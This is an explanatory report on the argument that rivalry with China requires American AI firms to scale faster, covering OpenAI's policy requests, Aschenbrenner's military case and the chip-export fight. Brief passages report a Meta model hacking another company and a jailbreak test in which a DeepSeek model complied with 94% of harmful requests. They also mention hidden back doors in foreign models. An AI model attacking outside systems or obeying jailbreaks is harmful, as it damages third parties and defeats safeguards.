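# Competition with China as an argument for scaling American AI faster

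## The argument and the countries it concerns

The competitiveness argument is the claim that American companies must build artificial intelligence (AI) faster because a rival country, nearly always China, has a state-backed effort to develop it. Executives, investors and officials have made the argument since 2017 in newspaper advertisements, Senate hearings and government strategies. They want to speed up commercial scaling, meaning private companies' expansion of data centres, of the training runs that produce new AI models, and of the products and revenue that pay for both.

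OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made a typical version of the argument in a letter of 13 March 2025 responding to a White House request for ideas about AI policy (OpenAI, 2025). It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that "is not wide and is narrowing". It then asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, a national effort to build data centres and energy supply, and more use of AI in government.

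### Five premises and a conclusion

Statements of the argument tend to pass quickly from the threat to the remedy. With the steps filled in, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A rival state is backing a serious AI programme.
2. That programme is close behind the American one.
3. Commercial scale secures a lasting national lead.
4. Rules, or a slower pace, would cost the United States that lead.
5. The rival would not hold back in return.

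Therefore American firms should scale faster, and government should clear the way.

OpenAI asserted the first two premises when it said the American lead was narrowing and called DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, both "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". The White House stated the third in its July 2025 AI Action Plan: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) relies on the fourth premise, directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws on the ground that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if they are to win. The fifth, that China would carry on, usually goes unstated. House Speaker Mike Johnson took it for granted in September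 2026 when he said that a moratorium on AI development would lose the competitive edge to China. Qi (2026) reported his remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

These claims differ in kind. Budgets and tests can partly settle whether China backs a serious programme and how close it has come. The claim that scale secures a lasting lead is a forecast, and the claim that Beijing would refuse to slow down is a guess about how it would respond to an offer nobody has seriously made.

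Two of the premises are also in tension. If a rival with far less money is only months behind, then greater spending has not so far produced much of a lead, and it takes a further argument to show that it will in future. The premise about rules also assumes that they would slow American firms more than Chinese ones. OpenAI tried to support this assumption by telling the White House that state laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones. But rules range from reporting duties to bans on training, and an argument against a ban does not automatically apply to a reporting duty.

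### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. That standard rises as models improve, so a country can improve its models every month and still fall behind. Analysts measure the capability gap between two countries' best models in test points or months of delay. A US Commerce Department analysis in May 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

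How much a lead of some months matters depends heavily on what one believes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), future AI that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, traces how officials under President Biden came to think that AGI was near and that whoever reached it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. Several of President Trump's advisers have rejected that view. For David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". So the premise that scale secures a lasting lead can refer either to reaching AGI first or to holding market share, and speakers do not always make clear which they mean.

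Both versions depend on compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. OpenAI gave the White House a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by a fixed factor. If one gain takes ten times the resources, two take a hundred times and three take a thousand. This is why AI companies have become so concerned with power stations.

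Under the same rule, though, a lead in compute is smaller than the raw ratio suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts US AI compute at about nine times China's. On OpenAI's rule, that is slightly less than one tenfold step (the base-10 logarithm of nine is 0.95). Anyone who thinks the advantage is decisive must therefore hold either that a single step is worth a great deal, as OpenAI does, or that compute confers power in some other way. Parrack suggests two other ways. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and it lets a country put more AI workers into the economy and, if needed, the military.

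American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips used for AI, which gives the US government leverage it has in few other industries. US export controls limit the sale of these chips and of chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, makes a domestic alternative to the American chips.

Such controls do not work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. DeepSeek releases its models this way, and in July 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS judged that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage. A country can evidently lead in the models people download while trailing at the frontier.

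### Who builds the models, and who pays

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Chinese developers that come up repeatedly are DeepSeek, Alibaba (an e-commerce and cloud company) and Zhipu AI (a younger firm that has gone public).

In a government project in the strict sense, such as the wartime Manhattan Project that built the American atomic bomb, the state pays, sets the goal and owns the result. American frontier AI does not fit this description. Investors and corporate partners fund it in the hope of profit. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer, while China's Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total. As of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock-market flotations that could be the largest on record, although OpenAI had postponed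 its own beyond the end of the year, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The US government buys AI, decides whether to regulate it, and speeds up permits.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are companies too, so "state-backed" needs a definition whenever someone uses it. A government may fund AI work, direct it or merely protect it from foreign competitors. The American industry is also state-backed under the loosest definition, since it has Pentagon contracts and federal help in selling abroad. China's industry may not meet the strictest definition, because Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute, which a state-led drive for AGI would require.

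It is odd, then, to answer competition from a country by helping private companies, and the kind of help proposed has changed over time. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to match it. By 2025 OpenAI had raised billions from other sources, and competition with China had become an argument for lighter regulation.

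### Why China, and why not the Gulf or Europe

China figures in the argument partly because its State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). American filings have cited the 2030 date ever since. The Council also acknowledged a gap between China and developed countries. OpenAI interprets the goal as a resolve to "overtake us."

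China also has the means to compete. In a second filing, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) counted 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in China during 2024, against 51 in the United States. The White House's summary of *America's AI Action Plan* likewise contrasted an American power supply that has stagnated since the 1970s with China's fast-growing grid. No other American adversary has comparable means. Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, has named Russia alongside China, but Russia has no developer near the frontier. Invoking China also helps win support in Washington, whatever the facts. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The argument can also be made without naming China, as in Trump's December 2025 order, which refers only to "adversaries".

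State funding for AI does not by itself make a country a rival. Gulf governments fund their own AI programmes, and the Trump administration made major AI deals with them. Janet Egan of CNAS saw those deals as an early sign that Washington was turning from restricting American AI technology abroad to promoting it. In a March 2025 letter, OpenAI divided countries along similar lines. Countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" would get the freest access to American AI, those with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China would face tighter conditions, and China and a few aligned states would get no access. OpenAI called all the countries outside that last group the "Total Addressable Market", a sales term.

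In this argument, Europe is a customer for American AI whose regulation is unwelcome. OpenAI complained that some American state bills copied the European Union's AI law. Yet Axios reported in May 2026 that Europe was eager for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the European Parliament had just agreed to weaken and delay its AI rules. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned that talk of American "dominance" conflicts with the aim of having allies build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on US cloud providers.

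### Chronology

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council releases its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Within a year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook is telling the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. ChatGPT comes out the following month.
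- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model that OpenAI rates as at best on par with several American ones. On the same day Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks cites R1 as proof that the revocation was right.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, with its declared goal of "global dominance".
- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies sign a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.
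- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace at once. Altman and Musk agree.

### One threat, opposite policies

By late 2026, people on nearly every side of American AI policy were invoking the Chinese threat. Some accept all five premises and want to scale faster. Supporters of tight export controls think that compute is America's great advantage and that selling it to China gives that advantage away. Nvidia and its allies think the United States wins when the whole world, including China, runs on American chips. Sceptics deny that Beijing is racing for AGI in the way Washington imagines. Other critics think racing is itself the danger, because it breeds mistrust and leaves less time to make the systems safe. Advocates of pacing, which means deliberately advancing frontier AI more slowly than possible while continuing to deploy it, believe the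 United States can slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

Several of these camps agree about China but disagree about points further down the list. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, does not dispute that AI would be dangerous in the hands of authoritarian powers, but argues that American companies could slow down without losing the lead if they did so together. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that after the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require testing of frontier models, with the power to stop unsafe ones. The competitiveness argument usually treats these two measures as conflicting. Johnson's remark that a moratorium would hand China the edge came three days after Heck's request.

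In *The Race to What?*, the newsletter writer Bauschard (2026) disputes a different step of the argument. Bauschard grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model is supposed to turn into military domination. This doubt about whether scale secures a lasting lead would apply even if the Chinese programme were as serious and as close as OpenAI has claimed.

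Positions inside the government are less consistent than the executive order suggests. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials who publicly resist regulation, citing the race with China, admit in private that a wholly hands-off approach is untenable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. On that view, a lead gives the United States bargaining power. The Chinese experts whom Qi quoted in September saw both slowing down and refusing to slow down as ways of containing China.

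Even individual speakers have shifted their positions. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president, signed the March 2025 letter about prevailing over Chinese AI. Fourteen months later, he told reporters that the world needed a system for governing AI and that China could be part of it.

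## The case for scaling faster

People who want American companies to scale faster believe that each further step in AI will be worth far more than the last. OpenAI explained this view in its March 2025 letter to the White House. Its rule of thumb is that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost, but it believes the social and economic value of those gains is "super-exponential". If so, value grows faster than cost and must eventually exceed it, and there is then no natural point at which to stop spending. OpenAI offered no data for its claim about value, although the argument depends on it. It also said that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that improving a model takes less and less time.

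On this view, a country that falls behind loses more with every step. It is less clear what the country loses, because the case combines three arguments: that AI will decide who is militarily dominant, that AI systems will spread the values of whoever builds them, and that AI will make the leading country richer. Speakers often conflate them. In 2025 a congressional advisory commission predicted that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control encryption, make breakthroughs in medicine and gain an asymmetric advantage, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). OpenAI used all three in its letter, switching between them to suit each request.

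### OpenAI's five requests

OpenAI first asked for preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March 2025, and the company feared that rules would differ from state to state. It proposed that companies voluntarily let a federal office test their models in return for protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The office would also warn companies of Chinese espionage and check foreign models for back doors. OpenAI connected preemption to competition with China by arguing that state laws might be enforced less strictly against Chinese companies than American ones. However, it did not estimate what compliance would cost American firms, and most bills never become law.

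On copyright, OpenAI wanted the government to defend training on protected works as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's consent. It argued that Chinese developers will use everything regardless, so if American firms lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This leaves out licensing, which would be slow and expensive to negotiate with publishers and authors but would still give American developers access to some books and articles. OpenAI also conceded that Chinese developers probably already have all the same data. Its complaint was therefore that American firms would be at a disadvantage, the size of which depends on the price of licences.

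The infrastructure request is more directly connected with China, which adds power plants much faster than the United States does. OpenAI wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were available for AI projects, and that without quick American action the money would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The company wanted the government to guarantee purchases of compute and to offer tax credits and loans. Because a power line can take ten years or more to complete, it also proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways. Special zones would speed up permits, perhaps with a national security waiver from environmental review. In its October 2025 filing, OpenAI called the state-by-state process one of the biggest barriers to building energy supply for AI, and welcomed the Department of Energy's move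 to streamline it.

OpenAI also urged federal agencies to use more AI, because China has ambitious targets for adoption in its administration, security services and military. Federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards, and OpenAI saw no clear evidence that the longer process protects government data better. The company also asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

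OpenAI's export proposals aimed to get countries around the world to adopt American AI rather than Chinese AI. The company expected China to use the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, to coerce countries that need both AI tools and construction money into adopting DeepSeek's models. It therefore wanted Washington to lift the caps on how much compute friendly countries may buy and to coordinate bans on Huawei chips, while keeping its controls on chip exports to China.

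The case for some of these requests depends much more on the Chinese threat than the case for others. Building power lines faster and reducing paperwork for federal buyers would be worthwhile even if China had no AI industry. On preemption and copyright, however, OpenAI was asking state legislators and authors to give something up, and competition with China was its main reason why they should.

### Military advantage

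The best-known version of the military argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner measured AI progress in tenfold increases of "effective compute", which multiplies growth in computing power by gains from better algorithms. He extended the trend and thought AGI was plausible by 2027. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, AGI would then take over AI research and, about a year later, produce superintelligence, meaning systems vastly more capable than people. Superintelligence would speed up every branch of science and technology, including weapons, so its owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

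Aschenbrenner compares the military effect of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. B5Y Podcast's *Discussing "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) recounts his other example, the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better technology routed a large Iraqi army within weeks. If superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a country only a year or two behind could be as badly outclassed as Iraq was.

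Aschenbrenner thought China could still win the AI race, partly because American AI companies guarded their work so badly that they were handing over the key secrets "on a silver platter". In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he said the outcome would determine "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". He thought a Chinese victory might produce a totalitarian order too stable to overthrow.

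A similar idea reached Congress in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI at the top of its recommendations. All 12 members voted for the report. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI more strictly than usual, as a system that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. The commissioners also described the two countries as "neck and neck" in critical technologies in general, with the leader varying by technology. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the phrase.

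Justifying faster growth for companies that sell chatbots and coding tools takes a further step. Aschenbrenner argues that revenue from AI products pays for larger data centres, which bring AGI closer. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than investment, but one that American natural gas could overcome. The products themselves may be less useful to the military than this suggests. OpenAI told the White House that models specialised in, say, classified nuclear work have no commercial market, so it wanted the government to fund them. Commercial scaling can supply the general model and the data centres, but someone still has to pay to adapt them for military use.

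Of the five premises, the military argument depends most on the one that scale secures a lasting lead, specifically in its AGI version. If superintelligence is decisive, reaching it months early could give the winner a permanent advantage, and even a modest chance of China getting there first would justify moving much faster. If it is not, a lead of a few months brings only a temporary advantage. Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety. He considered the reliable control of systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, and argued in *Situational Awareness* that America needs a healthy margin over China to solve it safely. So one purpose of scaling faster now is to let America slow down later, when mistakes are most dangerous, though only if it doesn't use its whole lead to go faster.

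### Whose values AI systems carry

The values argument concerns the AI that people will use every day for advice, news and government services, and it applies even without war or AGI. OpenAI contrasted "democratic AI" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", and defined the democratic kind by three principles. It should come from a free market. Developers and users should be free to direct it as they see fit, within common-sense safety standards. Governments should not use it to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. These principles are mostly about how people and governments treat AI, and only indirectly about what a model tells its users.

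In its letter, OpenAI also warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to do harm. It said that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data, and that the company's models are more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud.

If all of that is right, people are better off using American AI, but it takes a further argument to show that American companies should scale faster. OpenAI's ideas about diffusion provide one. Countries will build on whichever AI is available and affordable, and will then find it hard to switch, so American firms must offer enough capacity at a low enough price before Chinese firms do. This is a good reason to build data centres to serve customers around the world, but a weaker reason to train the next frontier model sooner, since a clinic or a tax office seldom needs the best model.

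Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different version of the values argument on 10 August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicted superintelligence within a few years and asked whether a few institutions would control it or everyone would have it. He was worried about American institutions too. If labs that build mainly for companies and governments take the lead, he wrote, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) read this as a possible reference to Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg also said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

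Zuckerberg's version of the argument therefore supports several companies scaling at once and distributing the results widely. It does not support a single company gaining a large lead, even an American one, because that would be the kind of concentration he fears. This position suits Meta, which has long favoured open release of its models but has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

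The values argument relies most heavily on the premise that a rival state backs the Chinese programme, and "backs" here has to mean that the state directs the work. If the Party can decide what DeepSeek's models tell people in Nairobi or Jakarta, every new user extends its influence. That influence is weaker, though not necessarily absent, if DeepSeek only obeys censorship rules and then publishes its weights for anyone to alter. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

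### Economic leadership

Advocates sometimes make the economic argument in the language of war. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The accompanying letter is mostly about budgets, jobs and electricity.

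Wang wrote in the letter, which Scale AI published, that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He estimated that the Chinese government spent about ten times as much as the American government on implementing and adopting AI. He also thought the American government was spending its AI money on the wrong things. Leading technology companies put roughly 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put about 90% into algorithms. Wang wanted the government to copy the companies' split, outspend China on putting AI to use, make every federal agency ready for AI by 2027 and aim for the cheapest energy in the world.

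Wang put the prize at up to 50 million new jobs and $15.7 trillion of output by 2030. Those are estimates of AI's effect on the whole world, and he did not work out how much of it depends on which country leads. Scale AI wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, tests of frontier models, and federal standards for those tests, and Wang did not ask for an end to regulation. Three months later he asked Congress to set up a "national AI data reserve", ensure enough power for data centres and avoid an onerous patchwork of state rules, according to The Japan Times.

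Zuckerberg's essay also links national prosperity to faster building. He argued that Americans will be more prosperous and secure if their country and its allies lead, but that "it is more difficult to build infrastructure here" than in China. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that he thought heavy-handed regulation could also make the US fall behind. The essay was awkwardly timed, because one of Meta's models had hacked another company only days before (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*), and such incidents are a large part of why legislators want rules.

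By then, the economic argument in Congress had moved some way from AGI. The chairmen who introduced the November 2026 House report compared Chinese open-weight models with telephone-network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models were widely used across the American economy. It called their release a deliberate strategy, backed by Chinese state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Its first group of recommendations was headed "Build the American Alternative".

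The USCC, the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project, also studied how open models might strengthen Chinese manufacturing in *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March. Such models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI. More factories then use AI and produce industrial data that nobody else has, which gives China an advantage it can build without the most advanced chips. In November the commission recommended independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. It also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale would not use up manufacturing capacity that American AI needs, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary.

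The step from "the United States should lead" to "these companies should scale faster" is easiest to make in the economic argument, because the companies' sales are a large part of that lead. The premise that rules and a slower pace would lose America its position needs the most support. The House Homeland Security Committee gave other reasons for the success of Chinese models: their low cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. It found no competitive American open-weight model at a price buyers want. Repealing a state safety law would not obviously produce one. Cheaper electricity might help, and so might an American company's decision to give a good model away.

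### Why private companies and not a government project

The USCC proposed to run its project through companies with shareholders, which may seem strange if AI could matter as much as the atomic bomb. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority, which moves an order ahead of others. The wartime Manhattan Project also depended on contractors, including the chemical company DuPont, but the government owned the bomb. The USCC's recommendation leaves open who would own an AGI.

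Wang wanted to rely on companies because he believed the way they divide their spending had made American commercial AI the best in the world. OpenAI similarly called America's builders, developers and entrepreneurs the country's "greatest competitive advantage". An authoritarian state can marshal energy, data and talent by command, so on this reasoning America should compete through private initiative, where it is stronger. OpenAI did not want state control, but it did want public loans and guaranteed government purchases to help with scaling. It also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give certain orders priority, to get turbines and transformers to data centres sooner.

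A government that owned the most capable AI would also hold the sort of power over citizens that OpenAI's democratic principles are meant to prevent, and Zuckerberg's fear of centralisation applies fully to it. This objection of principle is probably the best reason for preferring private firms, but it holds only while there are several of them. A single company with a decisive strategic advantage would be at least as worrying as a government with one, and voters could not remove its management.

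Aschenbrenner, who made the strongest claims about military power, did not expect private companies to stay in charge. In *Situational Awareness* he called a government AGI project inevitable and expected Washington to recognise the need for one around 2027. By his premises, if America could lose its lead through the theft of a model, and the labs cannot keep secrets from Chinese spies, then the labs are the wrong place to build AGI. Commercial scaling is at most an interim stage that helps pay for the data centres. Anyone who wants companies to keep control therefore has to rely mainly on the values and economic arguments, which give less reason to hurry towards AGI.

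A commission of the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, took a position in between. It concluded in June 2026 that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model showed that the United States needs "a new model of public and private partnership" to stay ahead.

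## Restrict chip sales to China or expand them

Anthropic and Nvidia both tell Washington that America must stay ahead of China in AI, but Anthropic wants to stop Chinese developers from getting advanced American chips by any route, while Nvidia wants to sell China some of them. Both companies accept that China's programme is serious and close behind. They disagree about what kind of scale would secure a lasting lead. Anthropic thinks it is the computing power in American hands, while Nvidia thinks it is the number of people and companies, including Chinese ones, who build on American technology.

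### Anthropic's case for restriction

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues for restricting chip sales by describing two possible futures. Anthropic says Chinese labs have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but are short of chips and the revenue to buy them. In response to the view that scarcity will make Chinese engineers more inventive, Anthropic argues that better algorithms get more out of a given amount of compute, but the experiments needed to find them also take compute. As AI models do more of the research, Anthropic expects the country with more chips to pull further ahead in algorithms as well.

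Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Anthropic says this is because Chinese labs evade the restrictions by smuggling chips or using them in offshore data centres, and copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If Washington stopped all this, Anthropic thinks it might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic gives no calculation for that range.

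The reasoning is also too convenient, because it would fit almost any gap. A wide gap would show that the controls work, and a narrow one would show that China is evading them. But separate evidence supports the claim of evasion. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia.

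Anthropic sees the competition as having four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who puts AI to best use in business and government
- global distribution, or whose technology the world economy runs on
- resilience, or who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy

The paper ranks intelligence first because better models also help to win customers. But it concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. This happens in its bad scenario for 2028, where Chinese models are a few months behind and Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. In the good scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match an American advance made in 2028.

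Anthropic's Mythos Preview model illustrates the value of such a delay. It can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April, and that month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Chinese state hackers would have been the first to use it. A lead therefore gives defenders time to repair their systems, a more modest benefit than a decisive strategic advantage and one that does not depend on AGI. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

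The paper also argues that a large lead would make caution easier, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic worries particularly about safety practices in China. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tried a well-known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, on models from both countries. One DeepSeek model then went along with 94% of plainly harmful requests, while American models did so for only 8%. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety and believes they will go best when America is far ahead.

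However, a national lead would not stop American companies from pressuring one another. Several American labs still share the frontier in Anthropic's good scenario, and OpenAI could push Anthropic to move faster even if every Chinese lab were two years behind. Beijing's behavior at the talks is also uncertain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shares Anthropic's view that being ahead makes an agreement possible, but a government that sees chip controls as containment might trust American safety proposals less as the controls tighten.

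The more chip restrictions slow China, the weaker the case for scaling American AI faster, because a country can lengthen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. Amodei relied on this argument when he called for a slower pace in September.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the opposite case on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (CSIS, 2025), he divides AI into five layers and compares the two countries on each. He says China has twice as much energy as America and builds infrastructure much faster, while an American data centre takes about three years. He also says China is well ahead in open models and its public is keener to use AI applications. He puts America about six months ahead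 in frontier models and "generations ahead on chips". Chips are therefore America's strongest layer, and the question is whether to withhold them from China or sell them.

Huang wants to sell to China because he sees chips as a platform. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's own programming system, and a whole industry has grown up around it. Huang told CSIS that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argues that if they cannot use American chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones, and China will develop and then export its own complete set of AI technology. He believes this already happened with 5G mobile networks. In his account, American policy was supposed to isolate Huawei but left it with a billion phone users to itself. Huawei used them to grow, then sold its equipment across the countries of the Belt and Road.

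David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, and he makes that the goal of policy. By that standard, a Chinese lab that trains its models on Nvidia chips is at least a partial American success. Anthropic would call it a failure, because the chips would make the lab's next model better.

Huang adds that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead, and that a richer country can afford a stronger military. But he told CSIS that the government should first keep sensitive technology from adversaries, then make sure that American companies get the best chips before anyone else, and only then spread American technology around the world. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written for a Senate hearing a year later, Huang (2026) said that America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. This standard is much less demanding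 than Anthropic's. America would easily meet it with twice as many chips as China, but that might not keep American models even a year ahead.

### The controls since 2022

American policy has moved back and forth between these positions. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100, to keep them from China's military and surveillance agencies. A year later it widened the rules to cover any processor built on the same designs, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. American firms then had to apply for special licences or reduce a chip's performance, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the limits. But Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they kept the best ones back.

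In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and placed controls on the trained parameters of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump was at first stricter than Biden towards China itself. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. It allowed them again in July after intense lobbying by Huang, and then decided to charge a 15% fee on the sales. In October, Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in South Korea. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met separately with Trump and Republican senators on 3 December, the day of his CSIS appearance. That month Trump announced that Nvidia could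 sell the H200, a powerful chip for training and running advanced models that had not been weakened for China, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, put the new policy into effect in January 2026. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The chips are made in Taiwan, so the government collects its share as a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

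Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and by early November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume.

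### The rules at the end of 2026

The law stayed the same after shipments stopped. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes the January rule, under which BIS considers licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are a separate issue, which Trump said he and Xi had not discussed.

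Until the latest change, in November, American law controlled the sale of chips but did not stop a Chinese company from renting remote access to them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

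"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

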